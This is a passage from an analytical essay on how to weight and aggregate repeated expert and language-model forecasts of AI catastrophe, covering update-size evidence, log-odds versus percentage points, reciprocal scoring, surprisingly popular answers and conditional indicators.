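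Atanasov and colleagues also applied Augenblick and Rabin's movement test. Excess movement averaged 0.006 for people with small updates and 0.074 for people with large ones. Overreaction to news could explain the larger excess, but so could a bad first estimate. Suppose someone forecasts 10% for events that happen 30% of the time and never updates before the events resolve. At resolution, the forecast moves to 0 or 100%, and movement averages 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Initial uncertainty was 0.09, so this person has an excess of 0.16 without having reacted to any news.

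An organiser can weight forecasters by the size of their updates without knowing why those who make small updates tend to be accurate, as long as the correlation holds. But the correlation is no reason to shrink anyone's revisions.

### From 81-day questions to 2100

The link between update size and accuracy depended on the type of question. In 73% of questions, the answer depended on timing, such as whether something would happen by a certain date, and the status quo held. The effect of update size was 0.087 on those questions and 0.028 on the rest, where the standard error was 0.022, so the effect there could easily be zero. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. That conclusion is too confident for update size, although only 165 people had answered enough of the other questions to be included.

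A question about AI catastrophe by 2100 depends on timing, and it will belong to the first group if there is no catastrophe by then and to the second if there is one. The evidence for trusting small updaters therefore holds only if there is no catastrophe, and the panel is trying to forecast whether there will be one.

Low estimates may explain part of the difference. When nothing happens, people who gave low probabilities from the start score well. They also make small updates, since someone at 3% can't fall by more than three points. Giving more weight to small updaters may then mostly mean favoring people who expect nothing to happen.

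The benefit of frequent updating may not carry over to forecasts for 2100 either. On an 81-day question, a month without the event uses up more than a third of the available time, so people who lower their forecasts will score better. By contrast, a month is only about 0.1% of the time left until 2100.

The researchers warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are far more common, as in clinical drug trials, where a few announcements provide most of the information. AI risk could be similar. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues said one finding about AI models would raise their estimate tenfold. If that finding were made, the forecasters to distrust would be those who barely revised their estimates.

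### Points, log-odds or excess movement?

A rise from 0.5% to 1% is half a percentage point, and a rise from 20% to 40% is 20 points, or 40 times as large. On the log-odds scale, the two changes are 0.70 and 0.98. Measuring updates in points therefore favours people with low estimates, regardless of their skill.

Giving more weight to forecasters who revise less can greatly change the average of a polarized panel. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the typical sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.12% and the typical worried participant from 25% to 20%. If we treat them as two people and weight each in inverse proportion to their change in percentage points, the sceptic gets 250 times as much weight, and the weighted mean of their revised forecasts is 0.2%. If we measure the changes in log-odds instead, the sceptic gets 1.6 times as much weight and the mean is 7.8%. With equal weights, the mean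 is 10.1%.

The invented panel from the first section shows how far the measures can disagree about who is jumpy:

| Forecaster | Old and new estimates | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Excess movement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 4% | 3 | 1.42 | +0.029 |
| B | 3%, 1% | 2 | 1.12 | −0.019 |
| C | 5%, 11% | 6 | 0.85 | +0.054 |
| D | 10%, 6% | 4 | 0.55 | −0.032 |
| E | 16%, 14% | 2 | 0.16 | −0.014 |

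C is the jumpiest in percentage points, and A is the jumpiest in log-odds. B is tied for the steadiest in percentage points but is the second jumpiest in log-odds.

Measuring revisions in log-odds is fairer to people with high estimates, but it exaggerates small slips near zero. If people answer in whole percentages, the smallest possible increase is one point, which is a change of 0.70 in log-odds from 1% to 2% but only 0.06 from 20% to 21%. A change to or from exactly zero is infinite.

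Excess movement is a worse basis for weights. Only A and C, the two who raised their estimates, have a positive excess. For any unlikely event that hasn't resolved, the measure mostly reflects whether an estimate went up. Weighting by it would give less weight to the forecasters who had become more worried.

Excess movement isn't the best guide to a forecaster's skill, even when outcomes are known. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared many possible signs of skill among the same 515 volunteers. Excess movement was a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.85 between halves of the questions. But excess movement in one half had a correlation of only 0.30 with error in the other half, compared with 0.45 for update size.

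Every measure works less well when there are few repeated answers. The 0.79 reliability of update size comes from comparing two halves with about 21 updated questions each. The standard formula for the reliability of shorter tests implies that with a single question, reliability would be about 0.15 and the correlation with accuracy would fall from 0.45 to about 0.2. In the tournament data, the effect of update size fell from 0.098 to 0.057 when Atanasov and colleagues included people who had updated on as few as two questions, instead of at least ten.

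### Shrinking everyone's revisions

If individuals tend to overreact, an organiser might think of shrinking each person's revision before averaging. Suppose we keep a fraction c of every revision:

corrected estimate = old estimate + c × (new estimate − old estimate).

Taking the arithmetic mean of both sides gives

corrected mean = old mean + c × (new mean − old mean).

The correction shrinks the mean's revision by the same fraction, so a mean that was moving too little now moves even less. In the private-signal example for inflation, shrinking every revision by a third would correct every individual but leave the average only 25% of the way to the truth, instead of 37.5%.

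If the panel has overreacted to shared news, shrinking the revisions helps, but the organiser can shrink the revision in the average directly, without knowing anyone's individual history. The same is true of the geometric mean of odds if we shrink the revisions in log-odds.

The median can move more when every forecaster revises less. The invented panel's median rose from 5% to 6%. If we halve everyone's revision, the new estimates are 2.5%, 2%, 8%, 8% and 15%, and the median rises from 5% to 8%, three times as far.

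#### Smoothing one person's answers

A more careful method tries to separate real changes of mind from slips. Suppose that a person's answer, in log-odds, is their considered view plus a random slip with variance R, and that the considered view changes between two surveys by an amount with variance Q. If we know nothing else about the person, the best estimate of their current view keeps a fraction

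(Q + R) / (Q + 2R)

of the reported revision. If Q and R are both 0.25, the fraction is two thirds, and a jump from 2% to 10% becomes a move to 5.9%. If Q is 1, because a lot has happened, the fraction is five sixths and the result is 7.7%.

Two answers per person can't tell us which case applies, because they reveal only the total variance of the revisions, Q + 2R. With a third answer we can estimate R, because slips tend to reverse and so give successive revisions a covariance of −R. (Overreaction that people later correct produces a negative covariance too, so this estimate of R can be too high.)

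*Probability aggregation in time-series* develops a much fuller model of this kind, which accounts for how each person's successive forecasts are related. It covers more than 2,300 experts who updated at irregular intervals, but they made many forecasts over two years, on questions that resolved.

Smoothing is most useful for following one person or a very small panel. In a panel of 25, independent slips with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds add an error of only 0.1 to the average, which changes the odds by about 10%. Smoothing would reduce that error a little but delay the panel's response whenever important news reached everyone.

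### How much could unequal weights gain?

Unlike uniform shrinking, unequal weights can let the average move further when the better forecasters have moved. Suppose A and C in the invented panel have found real evidence of danger and the others moved for no good reason. Doubling the weight of A and C in both years increases the average's rise from 0.2 points to 1.4. But weighting everyone in inverse proportion to their change in points makes the average fall by 0.6 points, because A and C made two of the three largest changes.

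Giving small updaters more weight may help only slightly, even when they are better on average. Suppose half of a large panel makes errors twice as large as the other half's, and all the errors are independent. If we knew who was in which half, we should give the better forecasters four times as much weight, which would cut the average's mean squared error by 36%.

If a revision habit correlated 0.45 with accuracy, using it to sort people into a more accurate and a less accurate half would place only about 65% of them correctly. The best weights would be about 1.4 to 1, which would reduce the error by only 3% compared with equal weighting. Weights of 4 to 1 would increase it by 14%. If the correlation were 0.2, as we might get from one revision per person, the best weights would reduce the error by only about 0.5%.

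These gains are much smaller than the difference between individuals in the tournament, where small updaters' final forecasts had Brier scores about a quarter lower than large updaters'. Averaging has already removed much of individuals' independent error.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also found that forecasters who made small updates tended to make first forecasts close to the group's consensus (the two measures had a correlation of 0.66). When a model could use both measures, along with other signs of skill, the effect of update size was 0.040 in one half of the data and 0.004 in the other. The effect of update frequency was more consistent, at about −0.03 in both halves.

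They nevertheless predict that behavioural measures such as updating habits would add a lot of value, mainly as inputs to weights, in a hypothetical public tournament on existential risk with questions lasting up to a hundred years. This is a judgment, and the evidence behind it comes from questions that lasted about three months.

### Recency and frequency weights

Tournament organisers do use the timing of forecasts, but mostly to discard old ones. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) shows what each step of a typical method contributed on 113 questions, open for an average of 102 days. Brier scores range from 0 to 2.

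| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of all forecasts | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Weights for past accuracy added | 0.217 |
| Extremizing added | 0.210 |

Discarding old forecasts helped about as much as weighting people by past accuracy, and far more than extremizing. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that prediction markets beat the simple mean of people's forecasts in an earlier experiment with more than 2,400 participants. Team forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, weighted people by performance and recalibrated the result.

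How many older forecasts to discard depends on the forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) estimated the best settings from three seasons of the tournament and applied them to the fourth. For teams of ordinary forecasters, it was best to keep the most recent 20% of forecasts. For superforecasters it was best to keep 53% or 73%, depending on the type of average, perhaps because they updated often, so fewer of their forecasts were out of date. The method also gave more weight to people who updated frequently, but this was "of secondary importance". The most accurate forecaster got 13 to 16 times the weight of the median one.

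Recency weights work partly because, as Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) note in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, individual forecasts should become more accurate as the resolution date approaches and information accumulates. But for a question that resolves in 2100, a forecast made in 2027 has little advantage over one made in 2026 unless something important has happened in between.

*Kairosis* (2024) describes a method that searches for points at which the distribution of forecasts changed. It counts forecasts instead of days because forecasts tend to arrive in bursts after news. A burst alone doesn't count as a change, since many people may return to a question without changing their view.

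Most AI risk panels answer in waves, so everyone's forecast is about equally recent. News can still arrive during a wave, as METR's new result did in LEAP's eighth, and the organisers could then give more weight to people who answered afterwards. People who skip a wave are a harder problem. If E doesn't answer in the invented panel's second year, discarding E's old forecast lowers the mean from 7.0% for all five people to 5.5% for the other four, even though those four had become more worried on average, up from 4.75% the year before. Keeping E's forecast at 16% gives a mean of 7.6%, which shows the rise, as does comparing only the people who answered both times.

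### What a panel needs first

A panel can estimate weights from revisions only if the same people answer the same questions at least three times, so that its organisers can separate slips from changes of mind. Each person needs to answer several questions; *Small steps to accuracy* required updates on at least ten. The questions should be about different events, because someone's forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 will usually rise and fall together and so count for little more than one. The panel must also let people give answers below 1%, or rounding will dominate the revisions of those with low estimates.

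The organisers must then use shorter-term AI questions that have resolved to check that a revision habit predicts accuracy among people like their own panelists. They should compare people who started from similar probabilities and include enough questions where the event happened. Otherwise they may just be rewarding low estimates again. As in the tournament, they should choose the weights on earlier questions and test them on later ones.

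Update frequency is unlikely to be useful even then. In the tournament, it reflected who chose to return to a question, and frequent updaters logged in more often and read more news. A panel that asks everyone at fixed times gives all participating members the same opportunities to update. Confirming an earlier forecast also means something different on such a panel, because a panelist with nothing new to say must still enter a number.

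By its eighth wave, LEAP had repeated only the question about AI's importance in 2040. With so little data on revisions, equal weights are safer than weights based on them.

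## What can replace outcomes that have not occurred?

A forecasting tournament uses outcomes to find its best forecasters and to give everyone a reason to be careful, but it can't do either for extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a manager who asks an employee for the probability that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm goes bankrupt, nobody gets paid, so the employee's best answer is zero, however high the risk. A forecaster who will be rewarded after 2100 for accuracy about extinction has the same incentive.

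An organiser can judge which panelists to trust by their record on questions that resolve sooner, by how well they predict one another's forecasts, or by whether they revise their own forecasts as they said they would when a warning sign appears. Language models offer another kind of evidence, because they can answer the same question any number of times.

### Accuracy on nearer questions

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those 38, which covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

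Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

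| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here because they expected faster change, but climate experts also expected faster change and did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

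Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions may reflect little more than a habit of expecting the status quo.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Aggregating forecasts therefore mattered much more than choosing which group's forecasts to use. Even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

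The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. If accuracy is unrelated to people's risk estimates, weighting the estimates by accuracy will barely change the average. But 38 questions may be too few to reveal a relationship. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the original superforecasters earned the title on more than 100 questions in a season of about nine months.

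#### Weighting only the part that was tested

An organiser could instead weight people by their record on AI questions alone. If the four outcomes in the table were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that AI advanced quickly, so their combined ratio may be little more than the largest single one, 3.7 to 1 for the Olympiad.

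This is evidence about who understands the speed of AI progress, and it should affect only that part of a catastrophe forecast. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 2% if progress is slow, but disagree about the rest:

| Record on AI progress | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 4% | 3.2% |
| Poor | 20% | 20% | 5.6% |

If we give the first forecaster four times the weight and average the forecasters' total risk estimates, we get 3.7%. If we use those weights only for the chance of rapid progress, that chance is 52%. Averaging the risk under rapid progress with equal weights gives 12%, so total risk is 0.52 × 12% + 0.48 × 2% = 7.2%. The first method gives extra weight to one person's reassuring view of the danger because that person was right about benchmarks.

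The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A person's opinion will settle that question, and some researchers want to score forecasts of catastrophe in a similar way.

### Forecasting the forecasters

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring, a method Karger and others introduced in 2021. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's judgments. The teams can find out within days how well they predicted each other's forecasts for 2050 or 2100. Karger and colleagues also recommend "shadowing", which means asking people for their own forecast of a distant event and, separately, for their prediction of what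 the other team will say.

Some evidence suggests that the reward makes people more careful. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and others in which 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no reward for accuracy, a reward based on outcomes, or a reward for predicting what a team of superforecasters would say. People in the last group were significantly more accurate than those with no accuracy reward. However, the superforecasters had a known record, and nobody has one on AI catastrophe. The experiment also did not test two ordinary teams predicting each other.

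Lehmann warns that rewarding agreement can create a contest to guess the majority's opinion. Suppose two players see a picture of a lynx and win if they write the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

In the private-signal example for inflation, an honest forecaster who sees a signal of 2 forecasts 0.5. If the others are honest too, their average will be a quarter of the true value, so this forecaster should predict that they will average 0.125. But if everyone submits such a prediction instead of a forecast, the average shrinks again and the best prediction falls to 0.03. As this repeats, everyone ends up reporting zero, the estimate they all started with, and their private evidence is lost.

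If everyone has seen the same signal, the best forecast and the best prediction of other people's forecasts are both 0.5, and no evidence is lost. Reciprocal scoring therefore works best for evidence that is already public. It discourages people from using what only they know, and averages tend to underreact because they neglect private evidence. Putting people on teams helps only if they can persuade their teammates and expect the other team to have found the same evidence.

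Shadowing avoids much of this problem, because organisers can average people's own forecasts and use their predictions of others' forecasts only to set weights. But those weights would still favour people who know what the group thinks. The XPT participants who were most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, so their own forecasts would get less weight, even though they could still be right about AI.

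Karger and colleagues say that organisers should trust reciprocal scores only if they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. Less volatility in people's risk estimates over time would be one sign of reduced noise, but it wouldn't be enough to show that reciprocal scoring had worked, because the scoring could also make estimates steadier by stopping people from reacting to private evidence.

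A related method, proxy scoring, rewards people for being close to the group's combined forecast. According to Lehmann, it improved accuracy about as much as rewards based on the Brier score in an experiment on low-probability events. But which forecasters it identifies as best depends on how we combine the forecasts. In the earlier panel with estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the person at 10% looks best if we use the mean of 12.6%, and the person at 2% does if we use the median.

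Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them for practical use yet. Many are so complicated that participants don't understand what earns a reward.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Predictions about other people's answers can also help an organiser find knowledge that only a minority has. In the "surprisingly popular" method, introduced by Drazen Prelec and colleagues, the organiser asks everyone for an answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. The organiser then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

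Suppose 100 panelists answer whether a new AI model passed a confidential safety test.

| | Number of people | Average prediction of the share who will say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 60 | 85% |
| Say no | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 100 | 75% |

Most people said yes, but only 60% did, when people expected 75%. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, at 40% instead of the expected 25%, and the method selects it. This makes sense if the 40 people who said no have seen the test result. They know that most others haven't, and expect them to assume that the model passed. The people who said yes don't know of any reason to disagree.

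But the table would look the same if the 40 had all read a false rumour that the model failed, and knew that most people hadn't heard it. So a table like this can't always show whether a minority that knows it is a minority is well informed or mistaken.

The same idea could help choose an extremizing factor. In the private-signal example, when the true value is x, honest forecasts average 0.25x, and people's predictions of one another's forecasts average 0.0625x. The second average is a quarter of the first, so we can infer that everyone gave their own signal a weight of a quarter. Dividing the average forecast by that weight recovers x. If the signal is shared, the two averages are equal and the average forecast needs no extremizing.

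Atanasov and Himmelstein mention a related method, minimal pivoting, that also uses people's estimates of one another's answers. These estimates would give an organiser some evidence of how much of the panel's information is private, but they wouldn't reveal shared overreaction. If everyone reacts 50% too strongly to the same news, they will also expect everyone else to do so, and their own forecasts will still match their estimates of others' forecasts.

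### When a prediction about panelists looks like a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

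One critic compared the mistake to reading a predicted vote share as a chance of winning. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of becoming president.

Panelists with very different views about AI can give the same answer. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 16% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 16%, or about 23%. Another gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects shares of 80% and 4%. The expected share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, also 23%.

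The difference affects forecasts of catastrophe. If we ignore the moderate case, and the risk by 2100 is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, the first panelist's estimate of the total risk is 2.8% and the second's is 4%.

It made sense for the institute to ask about panelists, because it can count their answers in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI has advanced. But the wording makes revisions hard to interpret. A panelist who raises an answer from 23% to 35% may have learned something about AI, or may only have decided that other panelists are easily impressed. One superforecaster who took part later admitted to misreading the question, and others may have too.

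A better survey would ask each person for their own probability and, separately, for their prediction of the panel's answers. The institute could score that prediction without having to treat it as the person's own probability.

### Indicators with stated consequences

An indicator is a nearer event whose outcome should change the estimate of a distant risk. Someone who gives the indicator a probability q of happening must satisfy the law of total probability:

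current risk = q × risk if it happens + (1 − q) × risk if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 4%. They also see a 25% chance that, by the end of 2028, an independent audit will find that a leading company has lost control of one of its models. They say their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise to 10% if an audit finds this and fall to 2% if none does. These answers are consistent, since 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

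A good indicator is one that we expect to move the estimate a lot. The expected squared movement is

q × (1 − q) × (risk if it happens − risk if it doesn't)²,

which is 0.0012 here. By the movement rule, this is also the expected reduction in uncertainty. The forecaster's present uncertainty is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, so the audit should remove about 3% of it. The table compares it with two other invented indicators for the same forecaster.

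| Indicator | Chance of yes | Risk after yes | Risk after no | Expected share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark record | 50% | 5% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Audit finds loss of control | 25% | 10% | 2% | 3.1% |
| AI seizes a data centre | 2% | 40% | 3.27% | 6.9% |

The seized data centre has the largest expected effect, but 49 times out of 50 the estimate will barely change. The audit is more useful for checking how people revise their estimates, because either result should visibly change them.

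Forecasters can disagree about how useful an indicator is. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the finding about self-copying AI models, which would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, would also change the worried group's estimate the most. But the sceptics thought this finding so unlikely that it would remove less than a tenth of a percent of their uncertainty. The worried group would also revise its estimate a lot depending on whether major powers fought a war lasting at least a year.

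A panel needs several indicators, and Karger and colleagues recommend choosing ones that are closely related to the long-run risk but not to one another. Five benchmark scores that all depend on the speed of AI progress would be a poor set.

#### Checking the revisions

If forecasters state in advance how they would respond to new evidence, their answers can expose a mistake before anything happens. Suppose a forecaster at 4% says the audit finding would raise their estimate to 10%, but they would stay at 4% without it. With a 25% chance of the finding, their expected future estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 4% = 5.5%. They should either raise their present estimate or accept that a clean result should lower it. Someone who reacts only to alarming results will tend to become more worried over time even if the risk is constant.

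Once the audit is complete, an organiser can compare the actual revision with the planned one, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs. Suppose the finding is bad and the forecaster moves from 4% to 18% instead of the planned 10%. In log-odds, the planned rise was 0.98 and the actual rise was 1.66, so they reacted about 70% more strongly than they had said they would.

Revising an estimate further than planned after a bad audit doesn't prove that the forecaster overreacted. Other bad news may have arrived in the meantime, or the audit may have found something worse than the question described. The forecaster may also have failed to imagine how serious such a finding would be, as Carlsmith did when he put his earlier estimate of AI risk too low. Asking for the conditional estimates again just before the result would leave less time for other news. Asking many people about many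 indicators would show whether forecasters usually revise their estimates further than planned, and whether they do so after good results as well as bad ones.

The check would also work for the panel's average, because every member learns the result of a public audit and none has private evidence about it that the average could miss. If members consistently move 70% further than planned, the average will overreact too, and an organiser could shrink the average's response to the next result.

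A forecaster can pass this check and still be wrong, because the check measures consistency with their own earlier view. Some forecasters may also learn something that should change their planned number but stick to it to look consistent.

### Language models that can answer again

Language models can forecast any question a panel can, but whether they already match the best humans on traditional questions is disputed. Scott Alexander thinks they do. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters scored better than its bots in four successive quarters, by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and were still ahead of individual bots on the site's leaderboard. The paper questions claims of parity based on tests with already resolved questions, because information about the answers can leak into the test.

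The comparisons aren't always fair. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with human forecasters. When it was updated in October 2025, a reader objected that it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. For a panel on AI catastrophe, whether a model beats that median matters less than whether adding the model's forecasts would improve the panel's average, which depends on whether the model makes different mistakes from the human forecasters.

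One clear advantage of models is that an organiser can run the same model many times on the same day with the same evidence. The spread of the answers directly measures noise, which a human panel can estimate only from repeated surveys. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The odds in a weekly series of single runs would then typically double or halve each week from noise alone. Averaging 25 runs each week would cut this typical change to about 15%. An organiser could also remove one news report from the evidence and measure how much the forecast changes.

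Averaging more runs of the same model removes random errors but doesn't add evidence. The runs share the same training and blind spots, so the average of a hundred is still roughly one forecaster's opinion.

#### How models revise

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting estimate predicted the later change in its estimate. A rational forecaster's changes shouldn't be predictable in this way. The researchers used another model to estimate the probability implied at each stage of the reasoning, then regressed the change on the starting estimate. The slope is the Martingale score, and a positive score means that high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones.

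Scores were positive in 51 of 54 setups where a model reasoned step by step. On forecasting questions they averaged 0.037, so with each step a model starting at 80% gained about 2 percentage points relative to one starting at 20%. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no score was clearly different from zero.

Augenblick and Rabin found the reverse in their volunteers, whose estimates tended to drift back towards the middle. Random errors can't explain the models' pattern, because an estimate that starts too high by accident will usually fall. Setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. But the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, date from 2024 and 2025, and the test covered their own reasoning, not their response to outside news.

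In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) tested how models respond to news, using 1,613 pairs of news items and Metaculus questions. They compared each model's revision with that of the Metaculus community prediction, and concluded that the models were often inconsistent or too cautious. The direction of the models' revisions (up, down or no change) matched the crowd's in only 22–35% of cases. When asked directly which way the news pointed, one model agreed with the crowd nearly half the time. The two larger models agreed with the crowd less often when they were also given all the earlier news.

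These results measure how far the models' revisions are from the crowd's, which may differ from how far they are from the right revision. Grilo's figures are some evidence that the crowd moves too much. If it does, a model that moves by the right amount will look too cautious. The crowd's revision also reflects everything its members have learned since the question opened, while in the main test the model saw only one news item. The sizes of the revisions are hard to compare because Yuan and colleagues rescaled the crowd's probabilities so that certainty becomes 0.73.

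Yuan and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had them state their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse for a risk near 1%. Frontier models may revise their probabilities differently.

Weekly forecasts of AI catastrophe from models would allow better tests, provided the tests account for noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes how to do this for AI agents that state their beliefs repeatedly. Its method uses the belief before last to predict the next change in belief, so that an error in the latest answer doesn't look like a reversal. Using this method with human panels would again require at least three answers from each person.

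Unlike a human panel's forecasts, a series of model forecasts may change because a company has replaced the model, even if nothing has happened in the world. Organisers should run the old and new versions side by side for several weeks so that readers can tell whether a change comes from the new model or from new evidence.
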